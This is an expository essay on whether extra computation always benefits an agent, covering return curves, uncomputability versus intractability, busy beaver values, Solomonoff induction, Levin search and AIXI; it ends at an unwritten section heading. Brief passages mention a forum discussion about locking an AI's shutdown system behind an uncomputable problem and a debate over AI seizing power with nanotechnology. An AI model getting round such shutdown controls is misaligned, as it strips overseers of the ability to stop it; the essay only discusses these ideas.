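# Does More Computation Always Give an Agent Something Useful to Do?

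## The question and the ideas it needs

An agent is a person, organisation or machine that acts towards some goal. It can use computation to forecast the weather, plan a delivery route or choose a chess move, and faster machines and better programs give it more computation to use. Whether the extra computation is always useful is a question for computer science and decision theory. It has also become a practical question as companies build ever larger computers for artificial intelligence.

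One common view is that useful computation never runs out, because some problems are so hard that no machine will ever finish them. Another is that most problems that matter in practice have good approximate solutions, so beyond some point a faster machine only refines results that were already good enough. Both views start from correct mathematics, and they seem to contradict each other largely because people use them to defend different claims.

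### Three claims about more computation

The weakest claim, that there is always another problem to compute, is a theorem. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program could solve within the old limit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry *Computational Complexity Theory*. Their proof constructs a problem specifically so that its answers differ from those of each program within the old limit on at least one input. The proof gives no reason to think that anyone would want those answers.

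A stronger claim is that more computation always improves some outcome the agent cares about. The digits of pi illustrate the difference, since there is always another digit to compute but a carpenter has no use for the tenth. *Implication of Uncomputable Problems* (Nathan1123, 2025), a question on an online forum, asks whether problems that no computer can solve might help people contain a powerful AI, for instance if the AI had to solve one to disable its shutdown system. Another user, Viliam, replied that such limits also apply to humans, and that an AI faced with one "probably just won't care". That seems right, because an unsolvable problem doesn't hinder an agent unless its goal depends on the answer.

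The strongest claim is that the total benefit has no upper limit. Steady improvement does not establish this, since a student's marks can rise every year without ever passing 100%.

### Three curves

The return to computation is how much an outcome improves with added computation. Amounts of computation vary so widely that it is convenient to state the return per tenfold increase. Let C be the amount of computation, and suppose the payoff follows one of three simple curves.

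| Computation C | log₁₀ C | 1 − 1/C | log₁₀ C, flat after C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.999999 | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 0.999999999 | 3 |

On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the payoff. Each unit still adds less than the one before, which is what "diminishing returns" means. The step from 10 units to 11 adds about 0.04, and the step from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.0004. Yet the curve eventually passes any given level, so its returns are unbounded. On the curve 1 − 1/C, the gains also shrink and never stop, but the payoff never reaches its ceiling of 1. On the curve that goes flat, an agent that has used 1,000 units gains nothing from the next billion.

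The logarithm and 1 − 1/C differ in how fast their gains shrink. Going from C to C + 1 units of computation adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/C on the logarithmic curve, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The same step on the curve 1 − 1/C adds exactly 1/(C(C + 1)), and the sum 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on stays below 1 however many terms are added. Observing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to tell whether there is a ceiling.

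An unbounded curve can still have a limit in practice. Reaching level 100 on the logarithmic curve takes 10¹⁰⁰ units of computation, and physics limits how much computation the observable universe can hold. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises this physical limit when discussing ideas of infinite intelligence.

The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a machine answers a share 1 − 1/C of questions correctly. The share always stays below 1, but the number of nines in it equals log₁₀ C, as the table shows, and grows without limit. Someone running a quiz will stop caring after two or three nines, but someone whose machine makes a billion decisions a day, each of which could injure a person, may want nine or more.

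### What no program can solve, and what takes too long

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow without judgement. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is an old example. It divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero.

A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve it for every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. The answer is obvious for many programs, but no program can determine it for all of them.

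A quantity is computable in the limit if a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on it, even if nothing signals that they have settled. For example, one can guess whether a program ever stops by running it and answering "it never stops" until it does. This answer is eventually right, but while the program is still running, there is in general no way to know whether the answer will change. With ordinary approximation, such as computing pi, a program can also report at each stage how large the remaining error could be.

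Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, observed that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the real question is how long they take. Computer scientists answer it by asking how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. They usually quote the worst case, the input of a given size that takes longest. This can mislead. For example, the sorting method Quicksort has a slower worst case than merge sort but is usually faster.

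Methods divide broadly into those whose number of steps grows polynomially with input size n, such as n² or n³, and those whose number of steps grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. If a computer can just manage inputs of size 60, a machine ten times as fast can manage size 189 with a method that takes n² steps, but only size 63 with one that takes 2ⁿ. The largest input the 2ⁿ method can handle follows the logarithmic curve as computing speed increases, which is one reason that curve appears so often. According to *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computer scientist Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that this sort of difficulty belongs to the problem itself, just as uncomputability does.

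With growth rates in hand, the remaining terms are short:

- P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Finding a greatest common divisor is in P.
- NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even where finding one may be hard. Anyone can quickly check a completed Sudoku.
- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast exact method for it or for any other NP-hard problem.
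- A problem is intractable if a program can solve it in principle, but with a running time that grows too fast to be practical on large worst-case inputs. Deciding whether White can force a win at chess on a board of n × n squares is intractable.

Treating polynomial-time algorithms as efficient and exponential-time ones as inefficient is a convention that usually works. Aaronson gives the counterexample of an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which would in practice be faster than a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

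Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable. If P and NP are the same class, a polynomial-time method exists for finding the shortest round trip and for thousands of problems like it. Most specialists expect the classes to differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they do at 96% on 24 November 2026.

For decades researchers conjectured that 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem in logic, takes exponential time. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute the conjecture, so even the word "exponential" now needs care. The new running time, given in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), still grows faster than any polynomial, so as far as anyone knows 3-SAT remains intractable.

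Mixing up "uncomputable" and "intractable" leads to wrong conclusions about what a faster machine can do. In an online discussion of whether a superintelligent AI could seize power using nanotechnology, a computational physicist judged some steps of the plan "probably incomputable". The physicist meant that nobody could get them right on the first few tries with almost no experiments. A reader objected that the word has an exact meaning, and that results about uncomputable or NP-hard problems concern whole classes of inputs. A particular instance may be easy because it has a regularity that a special method can exploit.

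An example from the physicist's own field is the band gap of a crystal, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. It follows from a single known equation, and for a fixed number of electrons a program could in principle solve that equation to any desired precision. But just writing down the state of the 28 electrons in a small unit of table salt, with space divided into only ten points along each dimension, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the universe.

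Physicists therefore approximate. A faster method, which needs computation that grows as the cube of the number of electrons, often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, which needs computation that grows as the fourth power, is off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The physicist estimates that a supercomputer that takes 16 hours to treat 1,000 electrons with the faster method would take about two years with the more accurate one.

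The band gap is intractable but not uncomputable in the strict sense, so faster machines and better methods make calculations of it more accurate, and it makes sense to ask how much more. If it were uncomputable, no future machine could be guaranteed to give the right answer for every crystal.

### Why approximations support both answers

Some approximations come with a guarantee. Suppose a city wants a camera on at least one end of every street and wants to buy as few cameras as possible. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but the city can follow a simple rule. It picks any street that has no camera yet, puts a camera at each end, and repeats until every street has one. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so every solution, including the best, needs at least one camera for each of them. The rule uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum, and its approximation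 ratio is 2. In general, the approximation ratio is the guaranteed worst-case ratio between the value of the solution found and the value of the best solution. On most street maps the rule may do better than its guarantee.

Hard problems keep a faster machine busy in the sense that it can work indefinitely towards an optimum that nobody can reach exactly. The city can always search for a plan with one camera fewer, and it never knows that the search is over unless it can prove that its plan is the best.

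The same guarantee also limits how much further search can improve the result. With a ratio of 2, more computation could at best halve the number of cameras. With a ratio of 1.01, it could save at most about 1%, however large the computer, and the last fraction of a per cent often takes far more computation than everything before it. If an early approximation happens to be very good, little improvement remains to be found.

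Informed people disagree about how much the remainder matters. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, asks what a proof that P = NP would let anyone do, besides break codes, that other methods cannot do today, and he reports that examples are running out. Codes are an exception because a key that is nearly right usually unlocks nothing, so approximation does not help. *Complexity no Bar to AI* emphasizes competition. A shipping company whose profit is a few per cent of its revenue would gain a major advantage over its rivals by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning, and a slightly better choice at each move wins most games of chess.

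These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Fortnow is asking whether there are whole kinds of task that computers still can't do, while the shipping example concerns the last per cent of improvement in a task they already do well. No theorem about running times can tell us how much that last per cent is worth. Its value depends on the stakes and on what rivals can do, and an agent also has to weigh it against the computation it requires.

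A ceiling applies only to a fixed task. A company with a nearly perfect route for today's deliveries can use a faster computer to plan for a larger fleet, or to replan every few minutes as orders come in. Whether that counts as more of the same benefit or a new one depends on the case. The nine cases below range from the busy beaver function, which no program can compute, to AI systems that design better AI. For each, the questions are what benefit extra computation brings, at what rate, and up to what ceiling, if any.

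## The busy beaver function: an endless supply of problems

For each whole number n, the busy beaver function gives the longest time that a program of size n can run before it stops. No program can compute it for every n, and nobody has found even its sixth value. Any computer could work on the function forever, so it is a good test of whether endless work is worth doing.

### Small machines and the halting problem

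The programs are Turing machines. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares. In busy beaver research, each square holds 0 or 1, the tape is endless in both directions, and every square starts as 0. The machine reads one square at a time. For each state and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If the machine reaches an entry with no instruction, it halts.

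Here is a complete machine with five states, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
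| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

It starts in state A and halts when it first reads a 0 in state E. This takes 47,176,870 steps, which few people would guess from the table.

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. If a program H could do this, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, whose input is the text of any program p. D uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, D enters an endless loop, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

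The proof relies on self-reference, an idea that *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) traces to the ancient Greek liar's paradox, "this statement is false". The problem remains unsolvable even for machines that start on a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing any input on the tape.

### A function that outgrows every computable one

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó wanted very simple examples of functions that no program can compute. One of them, S(n), is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take and still halt. This maximum exists because there are only finitely many n-state machines.

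Anyone who knew S(n) could solve the halting problem for n-state machines by running each one for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. An upper bound on S(n) would also work, so no program can compute S(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n.

A second argument shows that S eventually overtakes any computable function f, however fast f grows. A machine can use n states to write n ones on the tape, then a fixed number of further states, c, to compute f(2n) and write that many ones. This machine runs for more than f(2n) steps, so S(n + c) is greater than f(2n). We can assume that f never decreases. When n is at least c, 2n is at least n + c, so f(2n) is at least f(n + c), and S(n + c) is greater than f(n + c). S therefore exceeds f at every size from 2c upwards.

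This limits what a faster computer can achieve. A program can run all n-state machines side by side and record the longest run that has ended so far. The record never exceeds S(n) and eventually reaches it, so S(n) is computable in the limit. But no program can calculate, for every n, how far the record might still be from S(n). Adding that margin to the record would give a computable upper bound on S(n), which cannot exist.

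### How the five-state value was proved

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. A 1983 competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989, Marxen and Buntrock raised the record to 47,176,870 with a search that took about ten days on the computers of the time. Further searching could not have improved the record, but nobody could be sure of that until 2024, when an online collaboration completed a proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works.

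Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can hold any of 20 instructions or none, which gives 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, machines. The proof avoids most of them by filling in tables only as needed. It starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches an empty entry, and then creates one new machine for each way of filling that entry. If a machine never reaches an entry, the proof never has to consider what the entry might contain. Together with symmetries, such as swapping left and right, this leaves 181,385,789 machines. The proof settled them as follows, in simplified form:

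| Method | Never halts | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for a loop | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Finding a closed set | 6,011,759 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proof | 13 | 0 |
| Matching to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

A machine loops when it returns to an earlier arrangement of tape, position and state, possibly shifted along the tape. The closed-set method handles machines that never loop. It looks for a set of arrangements that includes the blank start, contains no halting arrangement, and has no step leading out of it. Finding such a set proves that the machine never halts.

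No general method worked on thirteen of the machines. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer taking a billion billion steps per second would need over 10²⁶ years to reach it. Researchers found the loop with a program that proves what long stretches of the run will do and then skips them.

The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof, verified the whole argument. It generated the machines, confirmed that the general methods are sound, ran those methods, and checked the individual proofs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Allen Brady's 1983 proof of the four-state value had depended partly on his own reading of long printouts. In July 2026 volunteers finished translating the five-state proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, with help from the AI system Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*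 (2026).

### Six states

The best lower bounds for six states are too large for ordinary notation. Mathematicians write 10↑↑3 for 10 to the power 10 to the power 10, a tower of three tens. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* traces the record from 436 steps in 1964 to more than 8 quadrillion in 1990, more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ in 2010 and more than 10↑↑15 in 2022. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor called mxdys raised it to 10↑↑11,010,000, and then to 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, which remains the record. Reading that last number from the right, a tower of eight tens gives the height of a second tower, which gives the height of a third. Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, joked that 10↑↑10,000,000 grains of sand would fill about 10↑↑10,000,000 copies of the observable universe, because dividing such a number by the grains that fit in one universe barely changes it.

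Nobody ran these machines until they halted. Shawn Ligocki, who has held the record, explained in a comment on Aaronson's post that the five-state champion and the last few six-state ones share a basic design. Each repeatedly applies a function to a number on its tape and halts when the result leaves a particular remainder on division. In the five-state champion the function is essentially multiplication, in the 2022 champion it is exponentiation, and in the latest one it builds towers of exponents. Researchers prove what each round does and calculate the remainders without carrying out the steps.

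Better methods have also settled more of the remaining machines than extra running time has. According to BusyBeaverWiki, one volunteer settled 11 of 2,728 undecided machines by running an existing program with much more computation. A new method by mxdys later settled 113 of 1,534 when first applied. Its success rate was about eighteen times as high, though the comparison is rough because the lists differ.

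On 30 October 2026 mxdys's list still held 1,303 undecided machines, out of about 33 billion. One of them, Antihydra, is equivalent to a puzzle about a sequence of whole numbers that starts with 8. If a number n is even, the next number is 3n/2. If n is odd, the next is (3n − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra halts if, at any point in the sequence, odd numbers have appeared more than twice as often as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as heads and tails in fair coin flips, the chance that Antihydra will ever halt is less than 1 in 10²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁴. Nobody has proved that it won't, and the value of S(6) depends on whether it does.

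Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, but both values have since been proved.

### What the numbers would be good for

A busy beaver value has one direct use, as a time limit for deciding whether a machine with that number of states will ever stop. The five-state limit is practical, because a modern computer can easily run 47 million steps, but few people need to know whether a five-state machine stops. The six-state limit is too large for any computer to reach.

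In Nathan1123's forum discussion about protecting an AI's shutdown system with an uncomputable problem, Viliam questioned whether uncomputability would add anything. Viliam argued that a designer who could lock the system this way could probably also build a lock that opens only for a proof that 1 = 0.

The research has produced two useful by-products, new ways of proving that a program never stops and problems of every difficulty for testing AI systems. These benefits come from the work of finding the values, and would be much the same if S(5) had turned out to be a different number.

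Knowing larger busy beaver values would, in principle, answer questions that mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first even number that isn't. It runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. An early version had 4,888 states, according to *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021). BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a later one with 25 states and one with 21 that Google DeepMind published in October 2026.

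Anyone who knew S(21) could settle Goldbach's conjecture by running DeepMind's 21-state machine for that many steps. If the machine had not halted by then, the conjecture would be true. But S(21) is larger than S(6), so no physical computer could complete the run. To prove the value of S(21), mathematicians would also have to establish whether each 21-state machine halts, including this one, so they would need to settle Goldbach's conjecture first.

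The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies tight limits on how unevenly the primes are spread, shows how such a question gets answered in practice. In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported a 744-state machine, built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. By October 2026 DeepMind had a version with 95 states. Running it could have disproved the hypothesis by finding a counterexample, but could never have proved it, because a machine that has not halted might still do so.

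On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. We now know by reasoning that the machine runs forever. Finding the proof also took computation, but Claude used it to search for an argument rather than to run the machine. Similarly, James Randels described a machine in 1965 that would halt if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, and Andrew Wiles's proof in 1994 showed that it never halts.

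Proof also has limits. O'Rear and others have built machines that search through every proof in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halt if they find a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, such a machine runs forever. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so set theory cannot prove that the machine runs forever, and therefore cannot prove the busy beaver value for that number of states. The smallest such machine known, from October 2026, has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Set theory therefore stops being able to prove the values somewhere between 6 and 215 states. Beyond that point, longer searches for proofs will not help without new axioms, which mathematicians would need some reason to trust.

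### Most programs are easier

The halting problem is unsolvable because of its hardest cases, and most programs may be easy to decide. In the five-state proof, running the 181 million machines and looking for loops settled 96.7% of them. The simplest closed-set method then settled all but 6,837 of the rest.

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved a general result of this kind in 2006, in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One*. Their method never gives a wrong answer, and the share of n-state machines it settles approaches 100% as n grows. The machines use a tape with a left end, and a machine that moves off that end crashes without halting properly. A randomly chosen machine with many states usually enters a new state at each of its first steps, so its moves are like coin tosses. It has a 1/2 chance of falling off at the first step and a 5/8 chance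 within three steps. The method only has to check whether the machine falls off before repeating a state, and the chance of this approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

The argument fails on a tape that is endless in both directions, like Radó's, because there is no end to fall off. Some ways of counting programs rule out any such result. Suppose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the computer ignores everything after an end marker. A program of k digits then has many longer versions that behave identically, and they make up 1/2ᵏ of all strings of any greater length. If a method never gave a wrong answer, and the share of strings it left undecided shrank to zero as the strings got longer, it would decide at least one version of every program. Trying the versions in turn until it decided one would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for this language, no error-free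 method can settle a share of programs that approaches 100%.

Even where most programs are easy, the result may not help someone with a particular question. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in a 25-state table, and a mathematician working on Goldbach's conjecture cares about very few of them.

### New problems that a faster machine can solve

The time hierarchy theorem, proved by Hartmanis and Stearns, shows that the endless supply of problems also includes solvable ones. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)*, credit the tightest known version to Stearns and F. C. Hennie. Let f(n) and g(n) be two limits on the number of steps for an input of size n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), and a machine can count out g(n) steps as it runs, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable within g(n) steps but not within f(n). For example, some problems are solvable in n³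 steps but not in n².

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. It uses a program D that takes the text of any program p, of length n, and runs p on that text for at most g(n) steps. If p answers yes or no within that limit, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers no. D always finishes within g(n) steps, so the problem it solves can be solved in that time.

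Suppose that a program q solved the same problem within f(n) steps. We can add meaningless comments to q until its text is long enough for D to finish simulating it. On that text, D gives the opposite of q's answer, so q does not solve the problem. The factor log f(n) covers the extra time D needs to simulate another program.

The theorem gives no reason to want D's answers, and it concerns only how running time grows over infinitely many inputs. A program can store the answers for any finite list of inputs, so the theorem never shows that a particular question needs the extra time.

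The theorem does apply to some problems that people did not invent for the purpose. Every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into positions in chess on an n × n board. A polynomial-time method for that game would therefore solve them all in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. This is why we know that n × n chess is intractable, whereas for NP-hard problems in general we only suspect it. But the result is about how the work grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't establish how hard chess is on the usual 8 × 8 board.

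## Ideal prediction: an uncomputable standard that can be approached

Almost every agent needs to predict something, unlike busy beaver values, which few people need. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method that eventually predicts well on any data a computer program could have generated. No program can carry out the method exactly, but programs can get closer and closer to it. The method therefore gives a standard for asking how much an agent's predictions could improve with more computation.

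### Weighing every explanation

Someone walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number is probably 4, but it could be 5 if the street uses 1 followed by the prime numbers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which gives this example, traces Solomonoff's method to two old principles. Epicurus's principle is to keep every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor is to prefer the simpler ones. Solomonoff made both principles exact by treating theories as programs and measuring simplicity by program length.

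The method, Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. Find every program whose output begins with the data so far.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every added bit of length, so that a program of n bits has weight 1/2ⁿ.
3. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the programs that print it next. The symbol's share of the total is its probability.
4. When the next symbol arrives, discard the programs that printed something else, and repeat.

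Suppose only two programs fit the house numbers, a 10-bit program that counts and a 13-bit program that prints 1 and then the primes. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives 4 a probability of 8/9 and 5 a probability of 1/9. If the next house is number 5, the counting program no longer fits. In reality infinitely many programs fit, including one that counts to 3 and then prints 17, but describing such an exception takes extra bits, which reduces the program's weight.

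M(x) is the total weight of the programs that fit some data x. It equals the chance that a computer's output begins with x if the computer reads its program from a series of coin tosses.

The largest contribution to M(x) usually comes from the shortest program. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. The chance that any program shortens the record of the tosses by 20 bits or more is less than one in a million.

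### Why no program can finish the sum

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that M is uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate M. A second program could then use it to print, at each step, a bit to which M assigns a probability of at most 1/2. M would therefore assign the first t bits a probability of at most 1/2ᵗ, which eventually falls below any fixed positive number. But because the second program has a fixed length, M must assign its output at least some fixed positive probability, however many bits it prints. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate M.

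A program can still approach M from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds each program's weight to the total once that program has printed the data. The totals rise towards their true values, so the predictions, which are ratios of totals, converge to the ideal ones. Solomonoff's predictions are therefore computable in the limit.

At any moment, though, some programs are still running and may later print the data. As with the busy beaver record, no program can compute, for all data, how close the current approximation is, because a reliable margin of error that shrank to zero would make M computable. The same limit applies to Kolmogorov complexity, since a search can keep finding shorter programs without showing that none remain.

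Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless as a guide to practice if programs cannot approach it in this way. Some natural variants of the method fail this test. One excludes every program that prints only a finite amount, and on some machines its values are not computable in the limit.

### A finite total error

Suppose the data are bits from a source that follows fixed rules, possibly with some randomness. At each step, the next bit has a true probability of being 0, and Solomonoff induction gives its own probability. The error is the difference between the two, so a fair coin toss causes no error if the prediction is 1/2. Let K be the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's true probabilities.

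Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the result with an added constant that does not depend on the source. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives K × ln 2 instead, because it counts the errors for 0 and for 1 separately.

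For K = 100, ignoring the constant, the total is about 35. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500, even in an infinite sequence. The expected number of errors above 0.01 is at most about 350,000.

The reason is easiest to see when the source has no randomness. The program that generates the data starts with a weight of 1/2ᴷ and is never eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each wrong prediction by the weighted vote eliminates at least half of what remains. After K wrong predictions, at most 1/2ᴷ is left. All of it belongs to the true program, so the vote cannot be wrong again. Chernov and colleagues point out that no method could guarantee much better, because each new bit of data reveals at most one bit about the source.

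Someone who knew the source from the beginning would make no errors of this kind. Knowing a 100-bit source in advance would therefore reduce the ideal method's total squared error over all future time by only about 35. For any computable source, the ideal predictor has only a finite total error left to remove.

Real predictors have no such guarantee for every source. For any program that always returns a prediction, a programmer can write a second program that runs it and prints the opposite bit each time, making every prediction wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the first, so Solomonoff induction would make a limited number of mistakes on the same sequence. The weather doesn't depend on forecasts in this way, but an opponent's moves might. If two players repeatedly bet on whether their coins will match, a player who can run a copy of the other's program can win every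 round. The loser would keep benefiting from a program that the opponent lacks the computing power to run.

The bound also doesn't specify when the errors will occur, and it can be far too high. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one random colour image of 512 × 512 pixels forever, with a whole image as each symbol. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. Any sensible method would predict the same image again after a few repetitions. Their refined bound accounts for what the first image reveals and allows only a small fixed number of errors.

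If only part of the data follows a rule, the errors can add up to infinity. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a record that alternates between whether the sun rose, which it always did, and a bit from an unrelated black box. The predicted chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow shrinks to zero. But for some outputs of the black box, it shrinks so slowly that the daily chances have an infinite sum, although the sum of their squares is finite. This should not worry ordinary forecasters, because a computable source produces such outputs with probability zero.

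The same work gives a more encouraging result for labelling tasks, such as telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The films may be very complicated while the rule for labelling them is simple. If the rule runs within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the labels has a bound that depends on the rule's length, not the films' complexity.

### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command for printing a certain picture, the picture has a very short program, and Solomonoff induction in that language gives it a high probability from the start. Critics therefore object that the method's preference for simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine (a machine that can run any program). Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough choice makes the error bound arbitrarily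 large.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the usual reply that only results holding for every universal machine count as predictions of the theory. Any universal machine can run a translator for programs written for another, so changing machines changes program lengths by at most the length of a translator, and the total error remains finite.

The reply works for endless sequences but is weaker for the amounts of data people have. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, the error bound for the 100-bit source could rise from about 35 to about 3,500, which would allow the worst possible prediction at each of the first 3,500 steps. Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice either. Young proved that any such average is itself a case of Solomonoff induction, so someone still has to choose the weights.

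### Methods that a computer can run

Several computable methods keep part of Solomonoff's guarantee. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions a computer can quickly check. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each n-bit program a share 1/2ⁿ of the time, and checks every answer they produce. If an n-bit program solves the problem, Levin search takes at most about 2ⁿ times as long as running that program and checking its answer, even if nobody knows in advance which program it is.

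The factor 2ⁿ does not depend on the size of the problem, so theorists can treat it as a constant. If P = NP, for example, Levin search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist. But 2ⁿ grows so quickly with n that the guarantee soon becomes useless, as the following figures show for a program that takes only a microsecond to run on its own.

| Length of the best program | Factor 2ⁿ | Time guaranteed by Levin search |
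|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text. A tenfold increase in computing speed lets the search reach programs only 3.3 bits longer, and a billionfold increase adds 30 bits, or less than four characters. The reachable length therefore grows with the logarithm of computing speed.

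Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the multiplying factor with 5. His algorithm spends 10% of its time listing proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit, 10% calculating those limits, and 80% running the program that currently has the lowest limit. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. If there is a method that takes about n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method. The extra time now comes as a starting delay, which more than doubles with each bit added to the length of the proof. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He also notes that researchers have used Levin search successfully when they handled it carefully.

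Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is harder to approach than Solomonoff induction, because it is not computable in the limit, as Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows. The paper also shows that a version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best is computable in the limit. The reply about the choice of machine also fails for AIXI, because an agent's actions affect what data it receives. Leike and Hutter explain in their work on Solomonoff induction that AIXI does not explore enough to correct the bias in its initial weights.

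AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t units of time per step. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it first searches all proofs up to a chosen length for programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. At each step, it runs these programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, it does at least as well as every program within the limits that has such a proof.

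The guarantee excludes programs that act well but whose estimates cannot be justified by a short enough proof. Each step takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t, and for programs of up to 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. The initial search for proofs typically takes far longer. Raising the limits brings AIXItl closer to AIXI, but no practical increase in computing speed would let AIXItl consider programs of useful length.

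### Neural networks as approximations

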